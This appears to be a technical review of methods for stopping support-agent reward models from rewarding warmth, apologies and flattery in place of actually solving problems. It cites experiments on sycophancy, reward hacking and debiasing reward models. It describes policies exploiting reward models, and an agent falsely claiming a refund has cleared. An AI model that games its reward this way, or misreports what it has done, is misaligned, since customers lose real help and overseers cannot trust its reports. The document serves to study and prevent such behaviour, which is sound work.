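The allowance grows with the length of the caption and is one to three vague phrases for a typical caption of 150 to 300 words. It is meant to discourage systematic hedging while tolerating the occasional uncertain phrase. A support team could likewise allow one apology per conversation and penalize the rest. Subtracting the penalty would work better than multiplying the score by a reduction factor, because Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, and shrinking a negative score towards zero raises it.

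An allowance discourages repetition, such as apologising in every message. It does not help with the problem in the four-cell example, where a single warm reply may be enough to get the extra 0.30. The allowance lets an agent apologise without penalty to the customer who was charged twice, whether or not the agent has done anything about the refund.

The size of λ matters as well. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018), an early experiment with sentiment rewards, penalised the system for repeating questions. Doubling the penalty from 2.5 to 5 left the rate of successful dialogues about the same, but raising it to 10 reduced the rate sharply. The researchers think the larger penalty outweighed the rest of the reward. This penalty was for repetition, not tone, but a penalty for apologising could outweigh the satisfaction score in the same way.

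### A probe instead of a list

Papadatos and Freedman detect sycophancy without a word list by applying a probe to the reward model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a reply. They trained the probe, a single-layer classifier, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and it classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly. Its output S replaces the phrase count in the formula, so the adjusted reward is R − λS. They set λ so that the typical variation in λS between replies to the same prompt was three-quarters of the variation in the original reward, which kept the original reward dominant. The same rule is a sensible starting point for a tone penalty because it adjusts to the scale of each reward model.

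In a test of the method, a chatbot commented on 300 poems, sometimes after the user had said that they liked or disliked the poem. The chatbot wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward score was selected. Choosing from more replies made the comments follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward, but less closely under the adjusted one.

Picking from 32 finished replies puts much less pressure on the probe than training would, because the model never learns to write replies that evade it. Papadatos and Freedman cite evidence that probes can be brittle. In preliminary tests on a second reward model, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty only reduced it further. The poem comments also differ from a support chat.

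A sycophancy probe trained only on questions of opinion classified all agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the earth is round. Examples in which the user was right were therefore added to the training data, with agreement labelled as acceptable. A tone probe would need similar examples, with apologies that the company owed labelled as acceptable and apologies offered in place of help labelled as bad. Someone would have to check the outcome of each example, though a few hundred is a manageable number.

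### Thanks that the agent asks for

Penalizing the agent's warmth doesn't stop a reward model from responding to the customer's thanks. Developers can prevent that by cutting each transcript after the agent's last substantive message, which hides the customer's closing turn. They would do this both when training the reward model and when using it, since a model trained on whole conversations may misjudge shortened ones.

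The agent's own farewell has to go too, since Meta's classifier gave high scores to farewells without ever seeing the user's answer to them.

The experiment by Labat and colleagues gives a good reason to distrust thanks as a sign of gratitude in customer service. Participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from their first conversation, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Of the messages that either side marked as gratitude, only the annotators marked 56%, and both sides marked 28%. Labat and colleagues suggest that annotators may have relied on explicit cues such as "thank you", which customers often type without feeling especially grateful.

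Hiding the closing turn sometimes removes the best evidence in the transcript. "Thanks, the money is back in my account" confirms a resolution, and "thanks anyway" suggests a failure. A more precise version would delete only the courtesy and keep the rest. That seems feasible, since three annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed gratitude (0.96, where 1 is perfect). Their agreement on annoyance was 0.32.

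Developers can also penalize the agent for seeking approval, for example when it asks for a top rating or asks whether it has made the customer's day. The detector should exempt questions that check the result, such as whether the refund has arrived, so that the penalty does not discourage useful questions.

### The nearest trial in training

No one appears to have published a trial of a support agent trained with a penalty on apologies or thanks, or with the customer's closing turn hidden from the reward. The closest experiment is in mental health counselling. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's next message, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. Their system, Dynalize, subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that a judge decides a reply has triggered.

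A second language model adds the penalties during training. Every five steps, it reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, and the system drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more. Over 200 steps, it found 20 habits to penalise. Several concern tone, including stock openers such as "Nice" and "Sounds good", reassurance that an exercise won't be a burden, and telling patients that they have made progress before they have said so.

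Baldo and colleagues measured quality with a separate benchmark of simulated counselling sessions, which a judge scores from 1 to 6. Without penalties, the score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of training, even as the reward kept rising. With penalties, it ended at 3.84. Two other judges also scored the penalised model higher. By the end of training, over 90% of the unpenalised model's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and about 60% began with "Okay".

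These results support subtraction as a general method more than they support penalising warmth in particular. The two penalties for excessive reassurance were added at steps 167 and 182, too late to explain much of the gain. Stopping the unpenalised run at its best point would also have achieved much of the benefit. Compared with that point, the penalised model scored 0.37 higher on natural, non-formulaic writing, but only 0.07 higher on clinical accuracy and 0.03 higher on the relationship with the patient.

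The experiment also gives some idea of how a fixed list would fare. Five of the 20 penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, target overlong explanations of the science behind an exercise, even though the system was supposed to reject duplicates. Either the policy kept developing new forms of the habit after each penalty, or the second language model kept describing the same habit in new words. When Baldo and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that marked the known habits as bad, the policy exploited it again, mostly through different habits.

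## The case for separating tone inside the reward model

A penalty based on a phrase list will miss some warm replies, because warmth has no fixed vocabulary and can even come from punctuation or the order in which a reply gives bad news. Before a reward model computes a score, its activations represent the conversation as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar values. If developers can find the part of this representation that tracks the agent's tone, they can keep it out of the score whatever words the agent used. If the separation were complete, a policy would not earn a higher score by rewording its apologies.

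An experiment on hedging supports this well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, paired plain answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used the pairs to find a direction in the representation that marks hedging, and removed it from five reward models that had been penalising hedged answers. When the original and corrected models preferred different replies on a much broader benchmark, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choice as expressing more uncertainty. One stock phrase was enough to find a direction that also covered other wordings, which a phrase list cannot do.

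Hedging is different from warmth, though, and the other experiments on separation likewise changed other attributes, such as length and stock openers, in general chat or maths answers. It is therefore an inference that any of these methods would work on agent tone in support chats.

### A second head for tone

The two-head design comes from work on length. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a disentangled reward model, which captures an unwanted attribute in a separate part that developers can discard. An ordinary reward model ends in one head, a small final layer that converts the representation into a score. ODIN has two heads on the same representation, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). It trains them with the usual Bradley-Terry preference loss, applied to the sum r_Q + r_L, and two further losses:

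length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

overlap loss = |w_Q · w_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of replies, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads. The length loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and makes the length score correlate highly with length. The overlap loss keeps the heads from using the same direction in the representation. After training, developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that this nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length.

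The second head is useful during training even though it is discarded afterwards. If people really prefer longer replies, a single head must score longer replies higher to fit their choices, and a length penalty worsens that fit. With two heads, the length head can account for this preference while the quality head accounts for the rest.

For a satisfaction reward, a tone score from a judge or classifier would replace the word count, and the sum r_Q + r_T would predict the customer's rating. Each of Labat and colleagues' four emotional categories could also have its own head.

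Unlike a word count, any tone score contains errors, and random errors weaken the correction. If the tone score correlates at 0.7 with the real tone, a real correlation of 0.30 between r_Q and tone is measured as only 0.21, so the loss penalizes it less. In a batch of 64 replies, chance alone moves the measured correlation by about 0.12, so the penalty is also erratic. Larger batches and a heavier weight on the loss can partly compensate.

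Systematic errors are harder to fix. If the classifier misses understated sympathy, the quality head can reward it without increasing the tone loss. If the classifier labels good news as warmth, "your refund has arrived" raises the tone score, and the team discards evidence that the problem was resolved when it discards the tone head. Training would then reproduce the classifier's errors inside the reward model, where they are harder to inspect than a gap in a word list.

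Zero correlation across a batch also doesn't guarantee that the quality head ignores tone. The head could reward warmth in unsolved chats and penalise it in solved ones, and the two effects could cancel out. Flat subtraction left this same pattern in the earlier four-cell example.

### Making the score independent of an attribute

A stricter goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that changing the unwanted attribute, and nothing else, leaves the score unchanged. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write this as

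r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and reply as they would have been if the attribute had the value z. In a support chat, the same refund message would get the same score whether the agent wrote it warmly or plainly.

Logs contain only one version of each message, so the researchers enforce a weaker condition that any invariant score must meet under their causal assumptions: the score must be statistically independent of the attribute. They sort replies into bins by the attribute and add a penalty for differences between the bins:

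loss = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It compares the averages of many smooth functions of the scores and takes the largest squared difference, so it can detect a difference in spread even when the mean scores match. With five tone classes like those in Arena's sentiment control, the sum would cover ten pairs of bins. A reward model can have the same distribution of scores in every bin without being invariant to tone, because rewriting an individual reply in another tone could still change its score.

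Wang and colleagues tested two versions. The unconditional version compares all the replies in each bin. The conditional version compares chosen replies only with chosen ones and rejected replies only with rejected ones. In each experiment, they trained a policy based on Llama 3 8B against the resulting reward.

| Attribute varied | Measure in the trained policy | Ordinary reward | Unconditional | Conditional |
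|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you are right." before the answer | Prompts where all 50 sampled replies had the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Mention of price in Yelp reviews | Bias in classifying reviews (0 is none) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Age, race and gender | Average effect on yes/no decisions | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The first experiment is the closest to agent tone. The researchers put the phrase in front of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. In every prompt, the user had already suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was never false, and the experiment varied a stock opener. The measure is lenient, because a policy that used the phrase in nine replies out of ten would produce it 50 times in a row for only about 0.5% of prompts. The fall to 19.8% therefore shows that the policy used the phrase less consistently, but it may still have used it often.

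In the second experiment, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative without relying on their topic. This is the reverse of removing sentiment from a score, because sentiment was the right answer. The experiment also shows that separation can reduce accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic in question fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 88% but left more of the bias.

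For the demographic experiment, the researchers sorted 35,567 chat examples into 60 groups and tested the policies on decisions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. Both versions reduced the average effect, but the effect of gender rose with the conditional version when only a name hinted at gender.

In another experiment, they varied length and compared 60 regularised models with 56 ordinary ones, many of which had an explicit length penalty. They report that the regularised models had better win rates at a given length, but they show this only in plots and don't summarise the gain in a single number. The comparison is still useful to a team choosing between separation and subtraction, because the alternative was a tuned penalty rather than an uncorrected reward.

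### Splitting the representation without a tone label

Both methods above need a measurement of tone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model designed to work without one. It splits the representation into a causal part, meant to contain what people care about, and a non-causal part, meant to contain attributes such as length and style. The reward head receives only the causal part.

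Three further components affect how the representation is split. An information bottleneck penalises the causal part for carrying more information than it needs to predict preferences. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so the model cannot just discard information. An adversarial head is trained to predict, from the non-causal part alone, which reply people preferred.

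A gradient reversal layer connects the adversarial head to the rest of the model during training. A gradient specifies how to change each weight to reduce a loss. The layer passes data forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Each update therefore improves the adversarial head's predictions while changing the encoder, which makes the split, to make them worse. Eventually the non-causal part should contain nothing that predicts preference.

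That goal is a poor fit for a tone confound. Warm chats get better ratings, so tone predicts the label, and the adversarial training pushes it out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs tone to reconstruct the representation, so the losses encourage the model to encode it in the causal part, which sets the reward. Only the bottleneck works against this, and it removes information that is redundant for predicting the label, so it can leave tone in even though tone predicts the label for the wrong reason. This follows from the design of the losses, and results on real support ratings might be better.

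The published results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones in a general chat dataset. They tested the reward models on pairs in which the opener appeared equally often in chosen and rejected replies. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. A model with a bottleneck but no non-causal part lost 4.0, so the bottleneck may account for most of the protection. They call this a test of sycophancy, but the attribute was a fixed opener, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

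CausalRM's scores also varied little with the length of maths answers. A maths policy trained on it gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time on the main tests, compared with 67.8% for one trained on the ordinary reward model. In general chat, a judge preferred the CausalRM policy's replies 55% of the time and the ordinary model's policy's replies 12% of the time, and called the rest ties. The maths result is more convincing because a program can check the answers, whereas a judge may favour a particular tone.

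### Editing a finished reward model

A company that already has a satisfaction reward can edit it without retraining. To find a direction for an attribute, Fein and colleagues average the representations of replies with it, subtract the average for replies without it, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction p. They then remove it from the representation h of each new reply:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

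With α at 1, nothing remains along p. If the reward head is linear with weights w, the new score is

w · h − α(p · h)(w · p).

Like Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, this edit subtracts from the score, but the amount depends on w · p, the extent to which the reward model relied on the attribute. The sign of w · p determines whether the edit lowers or raises the score of replies with that attribute. For example, if a reward model has learned from raw logs that apologies go with failures, w · p is negative, and the edit raises the score of apologetic replies.

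Fein and colleagues found opposite length biases in different reward models. An older model gave higher scores to long answers, while several newer ones scored short wrong answers above long correct ones, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Removing the length direction reduced both biases. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the direction also worked better than the smooth-curve calibration of Huang and colleagues when the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 replies to the same prompt. Removing the directions for length, hedging and position in a list together reduced average accuracy on the general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

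Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this preference without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The researchers conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful information.

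Fein and colleagues also count model-specific style among the biases that are hard to address with a simple probe. They measured how typical each reply was of each of ten language models and correlated this with the reply's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The researchers argue that a single direction is unlikely to capture such a style, because the style is entangled with content and can depend non-linearly on the prompt.

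Agent tone could be easy or hard to separate. Stock apologies resemble hedging phrases, and the tight clusters of emotional messages in the data from Labat and colleagues suggest that such apologies may be easy to locate. But a reassuring explanation of why a refund takes five days is both warm and informative, so it may behave more like agreement.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the representation alone and edit the weights of the reward head:

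w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C.

C is the average direction in which the representation changes as the attribute increases across ordinary replies. The fraction measures how much of C the reward head contains. At λ = 1 the edit removes all of it, and the new score no longer correlates with the researchers' internal measure of the attribute on the data used to compute C. Values above 1 subtract more of C than the head contains. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by no more than two points.

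The internal measure comes from a small network trained on natural differences between replies and on rewrites that raise or lower one attribute. For each new dataset, BiasReducer then ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines up to four edits, a step that needs no preference labels from that dataset.

Liu and colleagues tested the combined edits on five reward models. The figures are average accuracies in choosing the better of two replies.

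| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Edited | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | A better reply in a plainer style | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | A shorter reply that the user preferred | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Seven superficial qualities, such as length and assertiveness | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

A baseline called RRM, which fine-tunes the reward model on extra pairs, gained between 4.2 and 4.8 points on each. The largest gain needs some caution because the user preferred the shorter reply in every Arena-StyleConflict pair, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. A model can therefore score well on this benchmark by overcorrecting, although the limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, and the edited models still averaged about 50%.

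JudgeBiasBench includes a sentiment subset, which would be the most relevant test here, but Liu and colleagues report only an average over its seven subsets, even in the appendices. Sentiment is also not one of the seven attributes that BiasReducer can edit. The nearest is the use of emojis and exclamation marks. The gain of 6.9 points is therefore no evidence that the method removes a preference for warmth.

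The tests on generated replies used two small policies and one of the five reward models, a version of Mistral 7B. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N replies and the reward model picks one. With N at 256, editing reduced the share of picks that Claude Sonnet 5 judged needlessly wordy from 65% to 59% for Qwen3-4B and from 74% to 62% for Llama-3.2-3B. Quality barely changed, at 4.96 and 4.97 out of 10 for Qwen3-4B and 4.43 and 4.49 for Llama-3.2-3B.

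They also trained both policies with GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

| Policy and measure | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: quality out of 10 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Qwen3-4B: needlessly wordy | 53% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B: sycophantic | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B: quality out of 10 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
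| Llama-3.2-3B: needlessly wordy | 66% | 70% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B: sycophantic | 6% | 11% | 3% |

The edited reward prevented most of the growth in wordiness for Qwen and reversed it for Llama, with no loss of quality. Because the policies could exploit whatever the edit had missed, these results are stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs. But the test had only 100 prompts, so the sycophancy figures represent a handful of replies, and 80 rounds of training may be too few for a policy to find another way to exploit the reward.

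An edit that helps one reward model can harm another. The sycophancy edit alone improved one of the five models by 11 points on RM-Bench-Hard but made the Mistral model slightly worse on all three benchmarks. A company would therefore have to test a tone edit on its own satisfaction reward model.

### When solved chats are nearly always warm

The main objection to separating tone is that when agents are warm in nearly all solved chats, removing warmth also removes information about whether the customer got help. This objection also applies to subtracting an average.

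In the invented logs from earlier, agents solved 60% of problems and were warm in 80% of solved chats and 30% of unsolved ones. A perfect reward that depended only on resolution would correlate with warmth at 0.5. ODIN's tone loss and the unconditional MMD penalty would both penalise that reward, even though warmth has no effect on it. Wang and colleagues' condition assumes that the parts of a reply the attribute does not influence are also independent of it. This assumption fails when solving the problem makes the agent warm.

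The damage is easy to calculate from BiasReducer's formula. Suppose the representation has perpendicular directions for resolution and warmth, and the reward head weights them 0.50 and 0.20. Because problems are solved more often in warm chats, C contains both directions, with half as much resolution as warmth. The full edit, at λ = 1, changes the weights as follows.

| | Original | Edited using all chats | Edited using solved and unsolved chats separately |
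|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Warmth | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0 |

The ordinary edit removes over a third of the reward for solving the problem and turns the bonus for warmth into a penalty. An agent trained on the edited reward would learn to be cold. Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that choosing a different direction would not easily avoid this. When they replaced C with the direction their network used to represent the attribute, the single-edit version gained only about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6 to 16 points with C.

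The limit on lost accuracy might also miss the problem, because the team would measure accuracy against ratings that already mix warmth with resolution. Fein and colleagues observed overcorrection when they tested whether removing directions linked to stated confidence would make a reward model favour high confidence only for correct answers. In one model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with full-strength removal, but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. In another, full-strength removal reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

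The last column of the table shows the remedy. If the team calculates C within solved chats and within unsolved chats, then combines the two, resolution no longer varies with warmth and C contains only warmth. The conditional version of the MMD penalty uses the same idea, but it groups replies by preference. For support chats, the team has to group by refund records, repeat contacts or some other evidence of the outcome. Grouping by rating would not be enough. Among the top-rated chats in the invented logs, agents solved 88% of the warm ones and 63% of the plain ones, so warmth would still predict resolution.

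Outcome records help only if the logs also include plain successes and warm failures. Each makes up 12% of the invented logs, which is plenty. But if agents were warm in 98% of solved chats, 10,000 conversations would contain only about 120 plain successes, and many of those might be unusual in other ways, such as being one-line confirmations. If warmth and success always occurred together, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's overlap condition would fail, and more logs of the same kind would not help.

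A company can create the missing cases by randomly assigning its agent a warm or plain manner at the start of each conversation and recording whether the problem was solved. Warmth and resolution would then be unrelated unless warmth itself helps solve problems, which the trial would also reveal. A small trial may be enough, since Fein and colleagues fitted the length direction for one of their tests using 293 prompts. Tone is harder to measure than length, so it would probably require more.

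## The case for training on the same answer in different tones

Logs cannot show how a customer would have rated the same reply in another tone, because each customer received only one version. But a developer can write the other version as a counterfactual rewrite, which is a copy of the reply with one attribute changed, such as tone, and everything else meant to stay the same. If every solved and unsolved case appears in both a warm and a plain version, tone no longer predicts resolution, however strongly the two were correlated in the logs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of targeted intervention.

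A randomised trial of warm and plain agents would also break the link, but it needs more conversations because the customers in the two groups have different problems. Rewriting an answer gives two tones for the same case, so those differences cancel out. Rewriting is also cheap. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each.

### Measuring what the reward model pays for tone

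Before correcting a satisfaction reward, a company needs to know how much it pays for warmth. The quantity to measure is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(x, warm reply) − R(x, plain reply)],

where R is the reward model's score and the two replies are identical apart from tone. The obvious method is to have a language model rewrite each reply in the other tone and compare its score with the original's. Unfortunately, language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite.

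Reber and colleagues demonstrate the problem by changing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions would wrongly attribute the two-point increase to the first letter instead of the spelling.

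RATE solves this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", with the spelling still correct, and the review scored −5.6 again. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the right answer. Applied to tone, the estimate for each reply is

- R(plain rewrite, made warm again) − R(plain rewrite), if the original was warm;
- R(warm rewrite) − R(warm rewrite, made plain again), if the original was plain.

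The average over all replies estimates the ATE. A support team should also average solved and unsolved cases separately, because warmth may have a larger effect in one group than in the other, as it did in the earlier four-cell example.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change whether it makes a reply warm or plain, and that each unwanted change adds the same amount to the score whatever the tone. Spelling corrections plausibly meet both conditions. The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds promises only when it makes a reply warm.

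RATE did well in tests where the right answer was known. When Reber and colleagues added more and more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages drifted further away. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero as they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment.

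On real reward models, RATE found smaller effects than the comparison of averages for length, complexity and helpfulness, but larger effects for sentiment. A company that compared its warm and plain chats might therefore underestimate how much tone raises its reward. This is a reason to run the measurement on support chats, but the result may not hold there, because the sentiment in that comparison was a reviewer's opinion of a film, which differs from an agent's apology.

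### Four replies about a failed refund

Suppose a customer writes that an $80 refund has not arrived. The payment record shows that the refund failed because the customer's card had expired. The developer prepares four replies.

| | Plain | Apologetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | The $80 refund failed because your card has expired. I have not reissued it. | I'm so sorry about this. The $80 refund failed because your card has expired, and I'm afraid I have not reissued it. |
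| Resolved | The $80 refund failed because your card has expired. I sent it to your bank account instead, and the payment has cleared. | I'm so sorry about this. The $80 refund failed because your card has expired. I sent it to your bank account instead, and I'm glad to say the payment has cleared. |

These four replies make six pairs.

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| Plain unresolved, apologetic unresolved | Tie |
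| Plain resolved, apologetic resolved | Tie |
| Plain resolved, plain unresolved | Resolved reply wins |
| Apologetic resolved, apologetic unresolved | Resolved reply wins |
| Plain resolved, apologetic unresolved | Resolved reply wins |
| Apologetic resolved, plain unresolved | Resolved reply wins |

The pair of a plain success and an apologetic failure is the most useful of the winning pairs, because a reward model that relies on tone will get it wrong. The last pair adds little, since tone and resolution both favour the same reply. Both ties are necessary, because with only the tie between the two resolved replies, the reward model could still score apologies higher when the agent has failed. With both ties, the correction can differ between solved and unsolved cases, which a flat subtraction does not allow.

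The reward model also needs the payment record as input. Without it, only the words "the payment has cleared" separate success from failure, and a policy could learn to write them without sending any money. The developer can then add a reply that reports a payment missing from the record, and label it as worse than the honest unresolved reply.

Treating the versions as tied also means deciding that the apology should earn no reward. That seems reasonable here, since the company didn't cause the card to expire. If the company had caused the failure, the developer might rank the apologetic version higher among replies with the same outcome.

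A tie needs its own loss. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when either reply leads by two points. A satisfaction classifier trained on single conversations can use the same loss, applied to its scores before it converts them into probabilities.

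The classifier then has to fit both the ties and the ratings, which conflict. In the earlier invented example, unresolved chats got a top rating 50% of the time when the agent was warm and 20% when it was plain. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of these warm and plain chats, and adds one tie for each warm chat. The best fit to both predicts about 40% for warm chats and 30% for plain ones, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.09. Giving the ties ten times as much weight reduces it to about 0.01. A few ties among a large set of ratings might therefore change very little, so the developer should measure the gap again after training.

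### Benchmark results for winners and ties

Srivastava and colleagues' method, CROME, combines pairs that have a winner with ties in this way, though it doesn't rewrite tone. For each prompt, a language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a good answer to be worse in one of those qualities, or a bad answer to be better in one. In each of these "causal pairs", the better version is the winner. The researchers keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

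To create tied pairs, CROME attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so their remaining differences, including style, should not affect their scores. This avoids having to list superficial attributes in advance or edit them.

This approach builds on RRM, a 2024 method by Liu, Xiong and colleagues that appeared earlier as a baseline for BiasReducer. RRM creates extra training pairs by reusing answers written for other prompts. It labels an answer to the actual prompt as better than a good answer to a different prompt, and it labels two answers to a different prompt as a tie. At a help desk, this should make the reward model less likely to reward stock messages that fit any conversation, such as thanking customers for their patience. It would have less effect on the reward for an apology written for a particular refund.

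Srivastava and colleagues compared the three approaches on general data, using reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that read both replies together.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: picking the better reply | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench: the same after rewording and other superficial changes | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| RewardBench pairs where the better reply is at least 20 tokens shorter | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
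| Trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |

The length result is the most encouraging for tone, because CROME reduced the reliance on length without any pairs designed for it. The policy result is some evidence that the benefit lasts through at least one round of training. In the same comparison, a policy trained with ODIN, the two-head design, wrote replies about half as long but won only 41.5% of the time, so separating out length seems to have reduced quality somewhat.

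CROME may help less in support chats. A satisfaction reward model scores one conversation at a time, and among reward models of that type, CROME beat RRM by only 2.0 points on RewardBench. Most of that lead came from safety and reasoning questions, and on the hard chat questions CROME scored 3.3 points below RRM. Ties under unrelated questions also leave out the circumstances in which tone matters. For example, an apology may earn a good rating from someone waiting for money, but it would only seem odd under a question about a play.

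Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that are closer to tone rewrites. In one version, they paraphrased an answer and labelled the two wordings a tie. In another, they rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content but kept the worse answer's style. The figures are gains over RRM, in points.

| Ties added to the causal pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9.2 |
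| Unrelated question | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Paraphrase | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Matched content, different style | 3.4 | 12.5 |

The researchers write that every kind of tie improved on the causal pairs alone, but their own results contradict this. On RewardBench, only ties built from unrelated questions helped. On reWordBench, which tests whether superficial changes mislead the reward model, ties with matched content did best, and ties built from unrelated questions did slightly worse than no ties. A team worried about tone has more reason to care about reWordBench, so these results favour rewriting the same answer, provided the content stays the same.

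Kim, Oh and Lee apply the approach to length bias in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They train the reward model on pairs of replies designed to separate content quality from wordiness. The equivalent for tone would be the refund pairs above, which vary either the tone or the outcome while holding the other fixed.

### Flattery as the nearest test

The closest published experiment to removing tone with rewrites is the work on flattery in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy in chatbot replies. Its sycophantic replies mostly validate the user and mirror the user's language. One sample answer opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and contains no false claim. This makes it much more like an agent's warmth than agreement with a wrong answer would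 be.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to produce two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people chose between the two versions, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

Researchers retrained the reward models on pairs made from human preference data. They found pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, and kept the other reply as the winner. These labels are reliable because the winner was already better. But the feature now appears only in the losing replies, so with enough such pairs, a reward model can learn to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it.

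Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked well. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the reward models, or most people, preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | not stated |

Accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9% on average. The reward models also disagreed with people less often, by 15.1 points for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.6 points, even though the models chose longer answers less often overall.

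Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on 500 sycophancy pairs separately from that joint training, and the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of about 19, so the training may have made no difference. They attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already preferred the flattering version less often than people did.

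A support team could easily repeat this mistake. If its satisfaction reward already gives no bonus for apologies, or penalises them, then training on pairs in which the apologetic reply always loses would create or increase a penalty. Measuring the effect of apologies with RATE first would show whether the team has this problem. Labelling the pairs as ties would be a safer correction, because ties push both bonuses and penalties towards zero.

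In the same study, three language models used as judges preferred the flattering reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A satisfaction reward trained on such a judge's estimates could therefore have a much stronger bias than these reward models did. All the questions were single English messages, and the researchers did not train a policy on the corrected rewards.

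### Finding habits that nobody listed

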